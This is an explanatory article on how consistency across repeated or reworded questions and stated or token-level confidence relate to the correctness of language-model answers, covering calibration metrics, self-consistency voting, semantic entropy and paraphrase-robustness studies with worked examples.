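# Whether consistent answers are correct answers: agreement, robustness to rewording and confidence calibration in language models

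## What confidence, agreement and calibration mean, and how they are measured

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of writing to continue a text one small piece at a time. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models that have been further trained to follow instructions. People use them to answer questions, and the answers are equally fluent whether they are right or wrong.

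Checking every answer against a reliable source would show which ones are correct, but it would remove most of the reason for asking the model. So people look for signs of correctness that are easier to get. They repeat or reword the question to see whether the answer changes, or ask the model how sure it is. Software with deeper access can also read the probabilities from which the model picked its words. Each method produces a number that is easy to mistake for the chance that the answer is correct. It is possible to measure how closely the number matches that chance, and some of the terms for doing so come from 1950s work on weather forecasts.

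### Why the same question gets different answers

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From the text so far it computes a score $z_i$ for every token $i$ in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

The program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the computation for the next token. Engineers call this sampling. The symbol $\tau$ is the temperature, which the user or provider sets.

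Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" and, at temperature 1, gives Canberra a probability of 70%, Sydney 20% and Melbourne 10%. (The numbers are invented.) Lowering the temperature to 0.5 changes these to 91%, 7% and 2%, while raising it to 2 changes them to 52%, 28% and 20%. The order never changes. If ten people ask at temperature 1, about seven should get Canberra and three another city, which is normal when answers are sampled at random.

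The same prompt often produces different texts even at temperature 0, where the program always takes the most likely token. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines sent the open model Qwen3-235B the same request for information about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different texts. The texts differed because computers round as they add, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result, and that order depended on how many other requests the server was processing. After the engineers rewrote the routines to keep the order fixed, all 1,000 texts were identical.

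The 80 texts agreed for their first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 runs put Feynman's birth in "Queens, New York" and 8 put it in "New York City". Queens is part of New York City, so this first fork was no disagreement about the facts. Anyone who wants to count matching answers must first decide which strings count as the same answer. (Semantic entropy, a measure of how widely sampled answers spread after a program has grouped them by meaning, builds that decision into the score.)

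### Five signals

Token-level confidence comes straight from the sampling probabilities. For an answer $y$ of $n$ tokens to a prompt $x$, the probability of the whole answer is the product

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where each factor is the probability of one token after everything before it. Products shrink as answers get longer, whatever the answer claims, so researchers often take the $n$-th root, which is the geometric mean. Three tokens with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 have a product of 0.36 and a geometric mean of 0.71. To compute either, one needs the token probabilities, which providers usually release (if at all) as logarithms under the name "logprobs".

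The score applies to a particular string in a particular context, and changing the context can change the score greatly. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, kept the answers of five open models fixed and changed only the text in front of them. The answers had an average token score of 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The ranking of the answers by score also changed, so no rescaling would reconcile the two sets of scores. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found a different problem when models wrote out their reasoning first. If the reasoning ends by naming option C, that sentence biases the probability of "C" on the answer line.

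For P(True), the model receives a second prompt with the question and a proposed answer, and has to judge whether the answer is correct. The score is the probability of the token "True". An odd phrasing can lower the token-level confidence of a correct answer, whereas P(True) at least comes from a direct question about correctness. Like token-level confidence, it needs token probabilities, but *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) includes a variant that instead samples the verdict many times and counts how often it is "True".

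Verbalised confidence is the number or phrase that a model writes when asked how sure it is. Kim and Kang, for example, prompted for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". The method needs only the text of a single reply, which explains much of its appeal. But the model generates "90%" as it generates any other text, and the figure need not match the token probabilities. The figures also tend to be round numbers. Michael and colleagues tested eleven models from 2024 and 2025 on predictions of people's age at death, and 91.4% of the confidence figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five. The share was 61.1% for reasoning models, which are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer.

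Sample agreement, also known as self-consistency, is the majority answer's share of the $k$ answers a model gives when asked an identically worded question $k$ times. The majority answer is the most frequent one, even if it has fewer than half the votes. This measure requires only text access, but takes $k$ times the computation of a single answer. Ten samples give a rough estimate: if the model would give the majority answer 70% of the time in the long run, ten tries will usually produce it five to nine times. In the Canberra example, the expected agreement is 52%, 70% or 91% depending on the temperature, a setting that has no bearing on what the model learned in training, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without its temperature. Where models reason in writing, sample agreement has an advantage over token-level confidence because it counts how often different workings-out arrive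 at C, while the token probability describes the last step of only one of them.

Perturbation agreement is the share of answers that match when the experimenter changes a question without changing its meaning, for example by asking "Name Australia's capital city" or by reordering the same multiple-choice options. This measure also needs only the model's text output, but somebody has to produce the variants and check that they mean the same. Random sampling also causes disagreement. Two draws at temperature 1 from the *same* wording of the Canberra question match only 54% of the time ($0.7^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2$), so an experimenter who draws one answer per wording and finds 54% agreement has found no effect of wording. Working at temperature 0, or drawing several answers per wording, separates the effect of wording from that of random sampling.

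*Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls methods that read token probabilities "white-box" and methods that use only the model's replies "black-box". With some leading commercial models, outsiders are largely limited to black-box methods, using replies sampled at whatever temperature the provider has fixed. Michael and colleagues could get no token probabilities from OpenAI's o3 and could run it only at temperature 1. Users, rather than OpenAI's own documentation, report similar limits on other OpenAI models. A thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models", although one user there still got some token probabilities from GPT-5.1. A documentation page for the third-party software library LiteLLM, *gpt 6 astra*, reports that OpenAI rejects requests to that model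 that set a temperature.

### Calibration and discrimination

Suppose an experimenter has collected $N$ answers, each with a confidence score $c_i$ between 0 and 1, and a grader has marked each one right ($y_i = 1$) or wrong ($y_i = 0$). *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that the standard measures use only these scores and marks. Multiple-choice questions and arithmetic problems are easy to mark, but essays are much harder. Even short answers need a marking rule, and Kim and Kang's default is to accept an answer if it equals a reference answer or if one of the two strings contains the other.

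Confidence is calibrated when it matches how often answers are right, so that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, because a single answer is just right or wrong. Discrimination is how well confidence scores rank right answers above wrong ones, whatever their absolute values.

The most common measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into $M$ groups by confidence, often ten groups of equal width, and computes

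$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in group $m$, acc is the share of them that are right and conf is their average confidence. Zero is the best value. The absolute value drops the direction of the error, so Michael and colleagues also report average confidence minus accuracy. Across their question sets, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time, an overconfidence of 9 points.

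The Brier score skips the grouping and averages the squared misses:

$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(c_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. If an answer has a true chance $p$ of being right and the model reports $c$, the expected score is $(c-p)^2 + p(1-p)$. This is smallest when $c = p$, so overstating or understating confidence makes the expected score worse. Statisticians call a score with this property a proper scoring rule. Someone who picks at random among four options and always reports 25% has an expected score of 0.1875. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 four-option questions to 15 commercial models and asked for a probability with each answer. Five of the models scored worse than this random baseline.

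For discrimination the usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The name comes from a graph, but the quantity has a simpler reading. Pick one right answer and one wrong answer at random, and ask how likely the right one is to have the higher score:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Pr(c^{+} > c^{-}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr(c^{+} = c^{-})$$

where $c^{+}$ is the confidence of the right answer and $c^{-}$ that of the wrong one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The second term counts ties as half, which matters a good deal for confidence figures that cluster on multiples of five.

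### Two models and a hundred questions

Two hypothetical models each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. Model A states 70% confidence in every answer. Model B states 99% confidence in each right answer and 88% in each wrong one.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence when right | 70% | 99% |
| Confidence when wrong | 70% | 88% |
| ECE (ten equal groups) | 0 | 0.271 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.232 |
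| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |

All of A's answers fall into one group, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.70, so its ECE is 0. B's answers fall into two groups. Confidence differs from accuracy by 0.01 for the 70 right answers and by 0.88 for the 30 wrong ones, so B's ECE is $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.88 = 0.271$. A is perfectly calibrated and B is poorly calibrated, but only B's confidence scores distinguish all 30 wrong answers from the right ones.

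A has a slightly better (lower) Brier score than B. If answers are grouped by their stated confidence, the score is the sum of a penalty for miscalibration and a constant that depends only on accuracy ($0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$), minus a term for how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. For A, the penalty and the separation term are both zero, so the score is 0.21. For B, the separation term is 0.21, the largest possible, and the penalty is 0.232, so the score is 0.232. The Brier score therefore combines calibration and separation, and neither can be recovered from the total alone.

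In selective answering, a system answers only when its confidence passes a threshold, and otherwise abstains or hands the question to a person. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. The risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage as the threshold falls.

Model A has almost no curve. With a threshold of 70% or lower, it answers every question and gets 30% wrong, and with any higher threshold it answers none. With a threshold of 95%, Model B answers 70 questions and makes no errors. If the system also accepts ten of the answers with 88% confidence, coverage rises to 80% and risk to 12.5% (10 wrong out of 80). At full coverage, B's risk is 30%, the same as A's. Researchers often summarize the curve by the area under it, which Kim and Kang describe as the average error when answers are kept in order of confidence. That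 area is about 0.05 for B and 0.30 for A.

However, a user can't tell from B's figures alone that the threshold belongs between 88% and 99%. Someone who takes them at face value and accepts everything above 80% will accept all 30 errors. Finding the right threshold takes a batch of similar questions with known answers, but one can also use the same batch to correct B's figures, by reading 99% as 100% and 88% as 0%. Relabelling can't separate A's right answers from its wrong ones, because any new number for "70%" applies to every answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment than calibration. That seems right for a person who looks at one answer and one percentage. For a system that can check its threshold against known answers, the ranking, which AUROC measures, matters most.

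### How the choice of groups changes the ECE

The ECE of 0.271 for Model B depends on using ten groups. With five, the answers given at 88% and 99% confidence share the top group, where average confidence is 95.7% and accuracy is 70%, and the ECE drops to 0.257. That change is small, but wide groups can hide much larger errors. For example, a model might state 81% confidence on 50 answers, all correct, and 89% on 50 others, of which 35 are correct. Ten equal-width groups put all 100 answers together, so average confidence and accuracy are both 85% and the ECE is 0, even though the model is more confident on the batch it did worse on. Twenty groups separate the two batches and give an ECE of 0.19. *Non-Parametric Calibration for Classification* (2019) reports underestimates of this kind on real data with 15 groups.

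Very narrow groups cause the opposite error. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right, the number of right answers differs from seven by a little over one on average, so the group shows a gap of about 0.11 by luck alone. ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so lucky and unlucky groups don't cancel out. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that this bias was worst for perfectly calibrated models, and that groups with equal numbers of answers gave more accurate estimates than groups of equal width. In tests on image classifiers, *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that the ranking of models changed with the variant of ECE. An ECE reported without its grouping rule and number of answers is therefore only loosely comparable with other ECEs.

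### Why accuracy belongs beside the calibration figure

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse*, work through a case simple enough to do on paper. Let a model attach the same confidence $q$ to every answer and be right a fraction $a$ of the time. Then

$$\text{ECE} = |a - q|, \qquad \text{BS} = q^2 + a(1 - 2q)$$

If two models state 90% confidence on every question, and one is right on 85% of questions and the other on 60%, their ECEs are 0.05 and 0.30 and their Brier scores are 0.13 and 0.33. The first appears far better calibrated only because it answers more questions correctly. Neither model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, since it never changes.

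This also happens outside the toy case. Yang and colleagues compared small and large versions of the open models Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and GPT-OSS on five question sets, first with the raw scores and then with accuracy held equal. One of their methods keeps only the questions that both models got right or both got wrong. Another keeps every question but reweights the more accurate model's answers until the mix of right and wrong matches the other model's. With verbalised confidence and ECE, the reweighting reversed the order of the two models in 53% of the comparisons. It reversed far fewer in other settings, but a claim that bigger models are better calibrated still needs this check.

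Reporting accuracy alongside ECE is still not enough, since Model A would pass with 70% accuracy and an ECE of 0. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) criticize papers that report only those two figures, because a model can reach an ECE of 0 by always giving its test accuracy as its confidence. Constant confidence even tends to score better than the true probabilities. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) shows that, on earlier calibration measures, always reporting the overall success rate gives an error at least as low as reporting the true probability of each case. Chidambaram and Ge recommend reporting a score such as the Brier score with the ECE. An AUROC or a risk-coverage curve measures more directly how well confidence sorts correct answers from wrong ones.

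Most developers of large models don't publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed the public reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmark results but no calibration figures. They present the review as an illustration and say they may have missed isolated cases. The one exception they name is OpenAI's older report on GPT-4, which showed calibration before and after post-training (the stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and suit human preferences).

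## The case that agreement among repeated answers signals correctness

Most questions have one right answer and many wrong ones. A model that can solve a problem may reach the same answer by several routes. Its mistakes should mostly produce different answers, because a dropped minus sign leads to one wrong number and a misread sentence to another. So if a model repeatedly gives the same answer, that answer is probably right.

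Agreement can signal correctness even when a model is usually wrong. Suppose a model gives the correct answer to a maths problem 30% of the time and spreads the other 70% evenly over 14 wrong answers, 5% each. Two independent samples will both be right 9% of the time ($0.3^2$) and will match on a wrong answer 3.5% of the time ($14 \times 0.05^2$), so matching samples are right 72% of the time. A set of 40 samples will contain, on average, twelve copies of the right answer and two of each wrong one, so the right answer almost always wins the vote.

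This argument depends on the wrong answers being scattered. If the model gave the same wrong answer 70% of the time, two matching samples would be right only 16% of the time, compared with 30% for a single sample, and taking more samples would make the wrong answer more likely to win the vote. Someone who knows only that 30% of the samples are right can't tell these two models apart. *Which Answers Agree?* (2026) makes the general point that knowing whether each answer is right or wrong usually isn't enough to determine how well a vote will do, because that also depends on which answers match.

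### Voting over sampled reasoning

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) based a method on this argument in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. The usual practice then was to show the model a few worked examples, let it write out its reasoning, and always take the most likely next token. Wang and colleagues kept the same examples but sampled 40 chains of reasoning per question and took the majority final answer, ignoring the reasoning.

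In one of the paper's examples, Henry rides 60 miles, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far apart the stops are. Google's PaLM, taking the most likely token each time, subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. Two sampled chains of reasoning reached the correct answer, 25, in different ways. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

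The gains were large on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Model | One answer, most likely tokens | Vote over 40 samples |
|---|---|---|
| UL2 (20 billion parameters) | 4.1% | 7.3% |
| LaMDA (137 billion) | 17.1% | 27.7% |
| PaLM (540 billion) | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 60.1% | 78.0% |

The gains from voting were smaller on questions that rely more on general knowledge and less on step-by-step reasoning. PaLM went from 79.0% to 80.7% on CommonsenseQA and from 85.2% to 88.7% on the harder part of the ARC science questions. Varying the prompt helped much less than varying the reasoning. When Wang and colleagues shuffled LaMDA's worked examples into 40 different orders and voted over the results, GSM8K accuracy rose only to 19.2%.

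They also found that sample agreement correlated strongly with accuracy on GSM8K, and suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is uncertain. This goes further than claiming that voting picks the right answer, because a vote can do that even when the vote share is a poor estimate of the chance of being right. In the invented example above, the winner gets around 30% of the votes but is almost always correct.

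### Checking a passage sentence by sentence

Voting only works on answers that a program can match, such as numbers or option letters. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) extended the idea to free text. If a model writes twenty biographies of the same person and each gives a different birthplace, it is probably making the birthplace up.

To check a passage, Manakul and colleagues' program draws 20 more passages from the same prompt at temperature 1 and compares each sentence of the original with each new passage. They tried five ways of comparing, from counting rare words to using a model that detects contradictions. In the best one, a language model reads each new passage and judges whether it supports the sentence, with "Yes" scored as 0 and "No" as 1. The average over the 20 passages is the sentence's inconsistency score.

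Manakul and colleagues tested this on 238 Wikipedia-style passages written by GPT-3, most of them about people. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. Averaged over a passage, the inconsistency score correlated with the annotators' ratings at 0.78, against 0.58 for the best measure based on GPT-3's own token probabilities. With four samples instead of twenty, the correlation was still 0.76. When the researchers replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, it rose to 0.86. The model's own samples were therefore a fairly good substitute for a reference text, at least for a 2022 model that invented a lot about the people it described.

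### The consistency hypothesis

Voting and SelfCheckGPT share an assumption that Xiao, Bhattacharjya and colleagues (2025), in *The Consistency Hypothesis in Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models*, set out to test directly. They split it into three statements about the answers a model gives to one question:

- **Sim-Correct**: a correct answer is more similar to the other correct answers than an incorrect answer is.
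- **Sim-Separate**: correct answers are more similar to each other than incorrect answers are to each other.
- **Sim-Any**: a correct answer is more similar to all the other answers, right or wrong, than an incorrect answer is.

Sim-Correct, Sim-Separate and Sim-Any can give different results on the same question. Suppose a model asked repeatedly for Australia's capital answers Canberra 10 times and Sydney 20 times, and count similarity as 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Sim-Correct holds, since Canberra matches Canberra and Sydney doesn't. Sim-Separate is a tie. Sim-Any fails, because each Canberra matches 9 of the 29 other answers and each Sydney matches 19. Sim-Correct can therefore hold on a question where the majority vote is wrong. Sim-Correct and Sim-Separate are also useless in practice, because computing either requires knowing which answers are correct. Sim-Any compares each answer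 with all the others, so a score based on it can be computed without labels.

To test a statement, Xiao and colleagues measured the similarity of every relevant pair of answers, usually by the Jaccard coefficient (the number of words two texts share, divided by the number of distinct words across the two). They separated the similarities for correct answers, with mean $\mu^C$, from those for incorrect answers, with mean $\mu^I$. They then used a one-sided t-test, with the usual 5% cut-off, to check whether $\mu^C$ exceeded $\mu^I$ by more than chance would readily explain. They ran the test on whole datasets and on smaller and smaller random groups of questions, down to single questions, and recorded the share of groups that passed.

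Three of the eight datasets contained questions with short answers, two contained news articles to summarize, and three contained plain-English requests to translate into SQL database queries. Open models from 2023 and 2024 gave 30 answers to each item, five at each of six temperatures. In each dataset as a whole, correct answers were more similar than incorrect ones on all three statements. The gap was largest for Sim-Correct. For Sim-Any, the average similarity of correct answers was 0.22 higher than that of incorrect ones on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and 0.15 higher on the SQL dataset Spider. The effect was weakest for summaries, where two good answers can have few words in common.

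Part of the effect on questions and summaries probably comes from how correctness was measured. Xiao and colleagues marked those answers correct if their wording overlapped enough with a reference answer, and two texts that both resemble a third tend to resemble each other. The SQL results don't have this problem, because a query counted as correct only if it returned the right data when run.

The evidence is weaker for smaller groups. On Natural Questions, 60% of groups passed the Sim-Any test when each held five or six questions, and on Spider 80% passed with about four questions per group. Xiao and colleagues note that one question may provide too little data for a significant result. However, the test also treats pairs of answers as separate observations, and 30 answers make 435 pairs, so the p-values are likely to overstate the support for the hypothesis.

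A more basic reason a dataset can pass when its questions don't is that pooling compares answers across questions. Suppose one easy question has 30 identical right answers and one hard question has 30 different wrong ones. Together they support Sim-Any perfectly, yet neither question has both a right and a wrong answer to compare. The pooled result shows that the model tends to be right on the questions where it agrees with itself, but not that the most popular answer to a given question is right. It can still help someone decide which questions to pass to a human expert.

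Xiao and colleagues then used each answer's average similarity to the others as a confidence score. It reached an AUROC of 0.82 on the conversational question set CoQA, 0.80 on the trivia set TriviaQA and 0.74 on Spider. Other ways of averaging slightly raised the results on CoQA and Spider. On two of the SQL sets, all three statements held less well for a model with extra training on SQL queries than for one given only examples in its prompt. Xiao and colleagues suggest that the extra training made wrong answers less varied, although the two models also came from different developers.

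### Semantic entropy

Counting shared words is a crude way to test whether two answers mean the same thing. "It opened in 1998" and "It closed in 1998" share three of their four words but differ in meaning, while "Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" can give the same answer with only one word in common. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, grouped answers by meaning instead.

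Their method has three steps. It first samples answers to the same question, ten in their main experiments, at temperature 1. It then sorts them into groups, putting two answers together if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true then so is the other. The question counts as part of the context: "Paris" by itself entails nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. A second language model, GPT-3.5, judged the entailments. Each new answer needs checking only against one member of each existing group, and starts a new group if it fits none. Finally, the program computes the entropy of the groups, a standard measure of spread:

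$$\text{SE} = -\sum_{c} p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$, which the main version calculates by adding up token probabilities. A "discrete" version, for models whose token probabilities aren't available, uses the share of samples in the group and performed about as well.

For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, the discrete version gives

$$-(0.6 \ln 0.6 + 0.3 \ln 0.3 + 0.1 \ln 0.1) = 0.898$$

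in units called nats, which go with the natural logarithm. Ten answers in one group give $-1 \ln 1 = 0$.

| Sizes of the groups | Share of the largest group | Semantic entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100% | 0 |
| 6, 3, 1 | 60% | 0.898 |
| 6, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 60% | 1.228 |
| ten groups of 1 | 10% | 2.303 |

The two middle rows have the same sample agreement, but the entropy is higher in the row where the less common answers also differ from one another. In the first row, all ten answers match, so the entropy is 0 whether they are right or wrong.

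Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on five sets of questions with six open models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790. Entropy computed over the exact wording reached 0.691, which suggests that grouping answers by meaning explains much of the method's success. P(True) and a classifier trained on the model's internal states scored 0.698 and 0.687. The discrete version of semantic entropy also beat two simpler checks on 150 factual claims from GPT-4's biographies of 21 little-known people.

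The grouping can separate compatible answers. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, Llama 2 sometimes gave the year and sometimes the exact date. An exact date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer as doubtful.

The more important limit is that Farquhar and colleagues claim to detect only confabulations, their term for wrong answers that are also arbitrary, in that a different random draw would have produced something else. They exclude systematic failures of reasoning, misleading answers that training has rewarded, and errors that a model repeats because its training data contained a common misconception. In these cases the model gives the same wrong answer again and again, so entropy is low.

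The 0.790 nevertheless comes from a test that counted every wrong answer, whatever its cause. Farquhar and colleagues reasonably infer that a large share of those models' errors were arbitrary. But they withheld the passages that come with some of the question sets, because the models made too few mistakes to study when they had them. One would expect a model to guess when it has to answer a question about an obscure protein from memory.

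### Results on newer models

In more recent tests, agreement still predicts correctness, though often only weakly. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a positive correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer in all twelve comparisons for the GPT-4.1 family, ranging from 0.20 to 0.59. *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.653 for agreement among 100 samples from Qwen2.5-7B on 500 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test. Agreement also predicts correctness in diffusion language models, which repeatedly revise a whole draft instead of writing from left to right. In *From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026), a rise of 0.1 in the concentration of answers across runs was associated with 39% higher odds of being right, though 4.9% of questions had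 answers that were stable and wrong.

The accuracy gains from voting have shrunk. In *Self-Consistency Is Losing Its Edge*, Loo (2025) found that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 98% on the mathematics set MATH-500 with one sample and 99.6% with fifteen, and concluded that the method has become wasteful on problems like these. The gain may not justify the extra computation, but it removed four-fifths of the remaining errors, which is at most eight problems. Loo also had a second model choose among the solutions instead of counting votes, so the result is only weak evidence about whether agreement tracks correctness.

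Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured this scattering as the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match. In the invented example with 14 equally likely wrong answers, that chance is 7%. For the open model Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode, it was 19% on the competition problems of AIME, 49% on MATH-500 and 74% on the four-option science questions of GPQA-Diamond, where random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. With reasoning switched off, the figures fell to 10%, 30% and 61%. Wrong answers scatter much less than is assumed in the argument, and even less when the model reasons at length.

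Even so, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, for reasoning and non-reasoning models alike. On many problems most samples are right, so the vote corrects an occasional mistake no matter how the mistakes are distributed. Whether the wrong answers differ from one another affects the outcome only when some samples, but less than half, give the right answer. Althoubi found that reasoning made these hard problems rarer, which roughly offset the greater clustering of errors.

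Semantic entropy has performed worse on a newer model. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) applied it to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on seven datasets and got AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62, little better than guessing. Across the paper's tests, 39% to 99% of the questions with hallucinated answers, depending on the dataset, had all their samples in a single group and therefore an entropy of zero.

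These datasets are small, with 30 to 200 questions each, and Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by a numerical similarity score instead of mutual entailment. The grouping seems to explain some of the failure. On a set of financial texts full of easily confused names, standard semantic entropy scored 0.492, while a measure that uses the degree of similarity between the same answers scored 0.750. On handwritten cheques, the scores were 0.500 and 0.774. GPT-5.4's answers varied more when it was wrong, but the groups were too coarse to show this. But on the reading-comprehension set SQuAD, the finer measure scored only 0.549. Pawar and colleagues treated SQuAD as a task with a short document to read, whereas Farquhar and colleagues had left the document out, so GPT-5.4 had less reason to make the arbitrary guesses that semantic entropy detects.

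## The case for testing answers by rewording the question

People usually word the same question differently. One user types "What is the capital of Australia?", another types "Which city is Australia's capital?", and a third mentions that she is planning a holiday before asking. The correct answer is the same in each case, so if a model's answer changes, it depends on something irrelevant. Advocates of testing by rewording argue that such an answer deserves less trust than one that stays the same.

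Repeating a single wording can't reveal whether a model's answer depends on the wording. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model asked for Australia's capital answers Canberra 95% of the time and Sydney 5% of the time to one wording, and the reverse to another. Someone who resamples either wording will see about 95% of the answers agree and feel reassured. Two answers match 90.5% of the time when they come from the same wording, but only 9.5% when they come from different wordings.

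More generally, let $p_w(a)$ be the probability of answer $a$ to wording $w$, and let $\bar p(a)$ be its average over $m$ wordings. Then

$$\max_a \bar p(a) \;\le\; \frac{1}{m}\sum_{w} \max_a p_w(a)$$

The left-hand side is the agreement among answers drawn from all the wordings together, and the right-hand side is the long-run sample agreement for a typical wording. The two are equal only if the same answer is the most common under every wording. In the example, the left side is 50% and the right side is 95%.

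So rewording adds information, but the evidence that this information helps predict correct answers is weaker than the argument would lead one to expect.

### What an experimenter can change

| Change | Example | Why the answer might reasonably change |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Name Australia's capital city" | The new wording may ask something slightly different |
| Option order | Canberra moves from option A to option C | No good reason |
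| Format | A dash replaces the colon after "Question" | No good reason |
| Language | The same question in Spanish | The translation may be loose |
| Surrounding context | An unrelated sentence about travel comes first | The sentence may contain a hint |
| Time | The same question every day | The facts may have changed |
| Pushback | "I'm fairly sure it's Sydney" | The user may be right |

Researchers were using such tests before chatbots became popular. *Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists several earlier results. Gan and Ng found in 2019 that question-answering systems lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, and Elazar and colleagues found in 2021 that language models often answered paraphrased factual queries inconsistently. Sclar and colleagues later found that trivial formatting changes could shift a model's accuracy by up to 76 points.

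### Paraphrase consistency

Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, give perturbation agreement a simple definition for paraphrases. Write $k$ paraphrases of a question $x$, and let the model answer each one by always taking the most likely token, so that random sampling plays no part. If $a_i$ is the answer to the $i$-th paraphrase, the paraphrase consistency is the share of answers that match the most common one:

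$$\text{PC@}k(x) = \frac{\max_a |\{i : a_i = a\}|}{k}$$

Semantic Stability is the average of PC@$k$ over a set of questions. Suppose five wordings of the Canberra question produce "Canberra" four times and "Sydney" once, so PC@5 is 0.8. Suppose also that five wordings of "Which country has the most time zones?" produce "Russia" every time, so PC@5 is 1. Semantic Stability over the two questions is 0.9, although "Russia" is wrong. France has the most time zones because of its overseas territories.

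Flouro and Chadwick measured a Semantic Stability of 23.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small open model, and 55.9% after removing about a third of its parameters and retraining it to imitate a larger model. Both work at SparseTech, which is seeking a patent on the compression method. Some of the disagreement was probably only in formatting, since they mention that the uncompressed model gave its arithmetic answers in different formats. But on a separate set of 50 factual prompts, compression lowered stability from 0.44 to 0.23.

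The paper's title follows from Flouro and Chadwick's definition of "hallucination", which covers only answers that vary between paraphrases. They classify stable wrong answers as bias or missing knowledge. This distinction may not matter to someone who receives a wrong answer.

### How often answers change

Faghih and colleagues ran a much broader test. They took questions from SimpleQA (obscure facts), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and the mathematics sets GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote paraphrases of each question, and a program discarded any that shared 80% or more of their words with the original. The rest had to pass two checks that they kept the original meaning, one by GPT-4.1-mini and one by a separate model that tests whether two texts entail each other. Thirteen models, the newest from 2025, then answered every wording at a setting meant to remove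 random sampling.

Average accuracy usually moved by less than five points between the original wording and the paraphrases, but individual questions were much less steady. Faghih and colleagues compared the grade for the original wording with the most common grade across all the wordings of that question, and found that the two differed for up to 23% of questions. Up to 47% of the sets of wordings contained at least two different grades. Both maxima come from Qwen3-0.6B, the smallest model in the study. The figures for GPT-4.1 were lower:

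| GPT-4.1 on | Original grade differs from the most common grade | Wordings received more than one grade |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 4.9% | 7.7% |

Average accuracy doesn't show this because gains and losses cancel. For Qwen3-1.7B on TruthfulQA, the two grades differed on 23% of questions, yet accuracy was 16.9% either way. Qwen3 models changed their answers less when they were larger or when they reasoned at length first.

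On the two factual sets, an answer could be graded correct, incorrect or "not attempted", so a model that declined one wording and gave a wrong answer to the next counted as unstable. Qwen3-1.7B received mixed grades on 47% of SimpleQA questions but was right on only about 1% of them, so it must mostly have been switching between wrong answers and refusals. But a model that named five different wrong people would be graded "incorrect" five times and count as stable.

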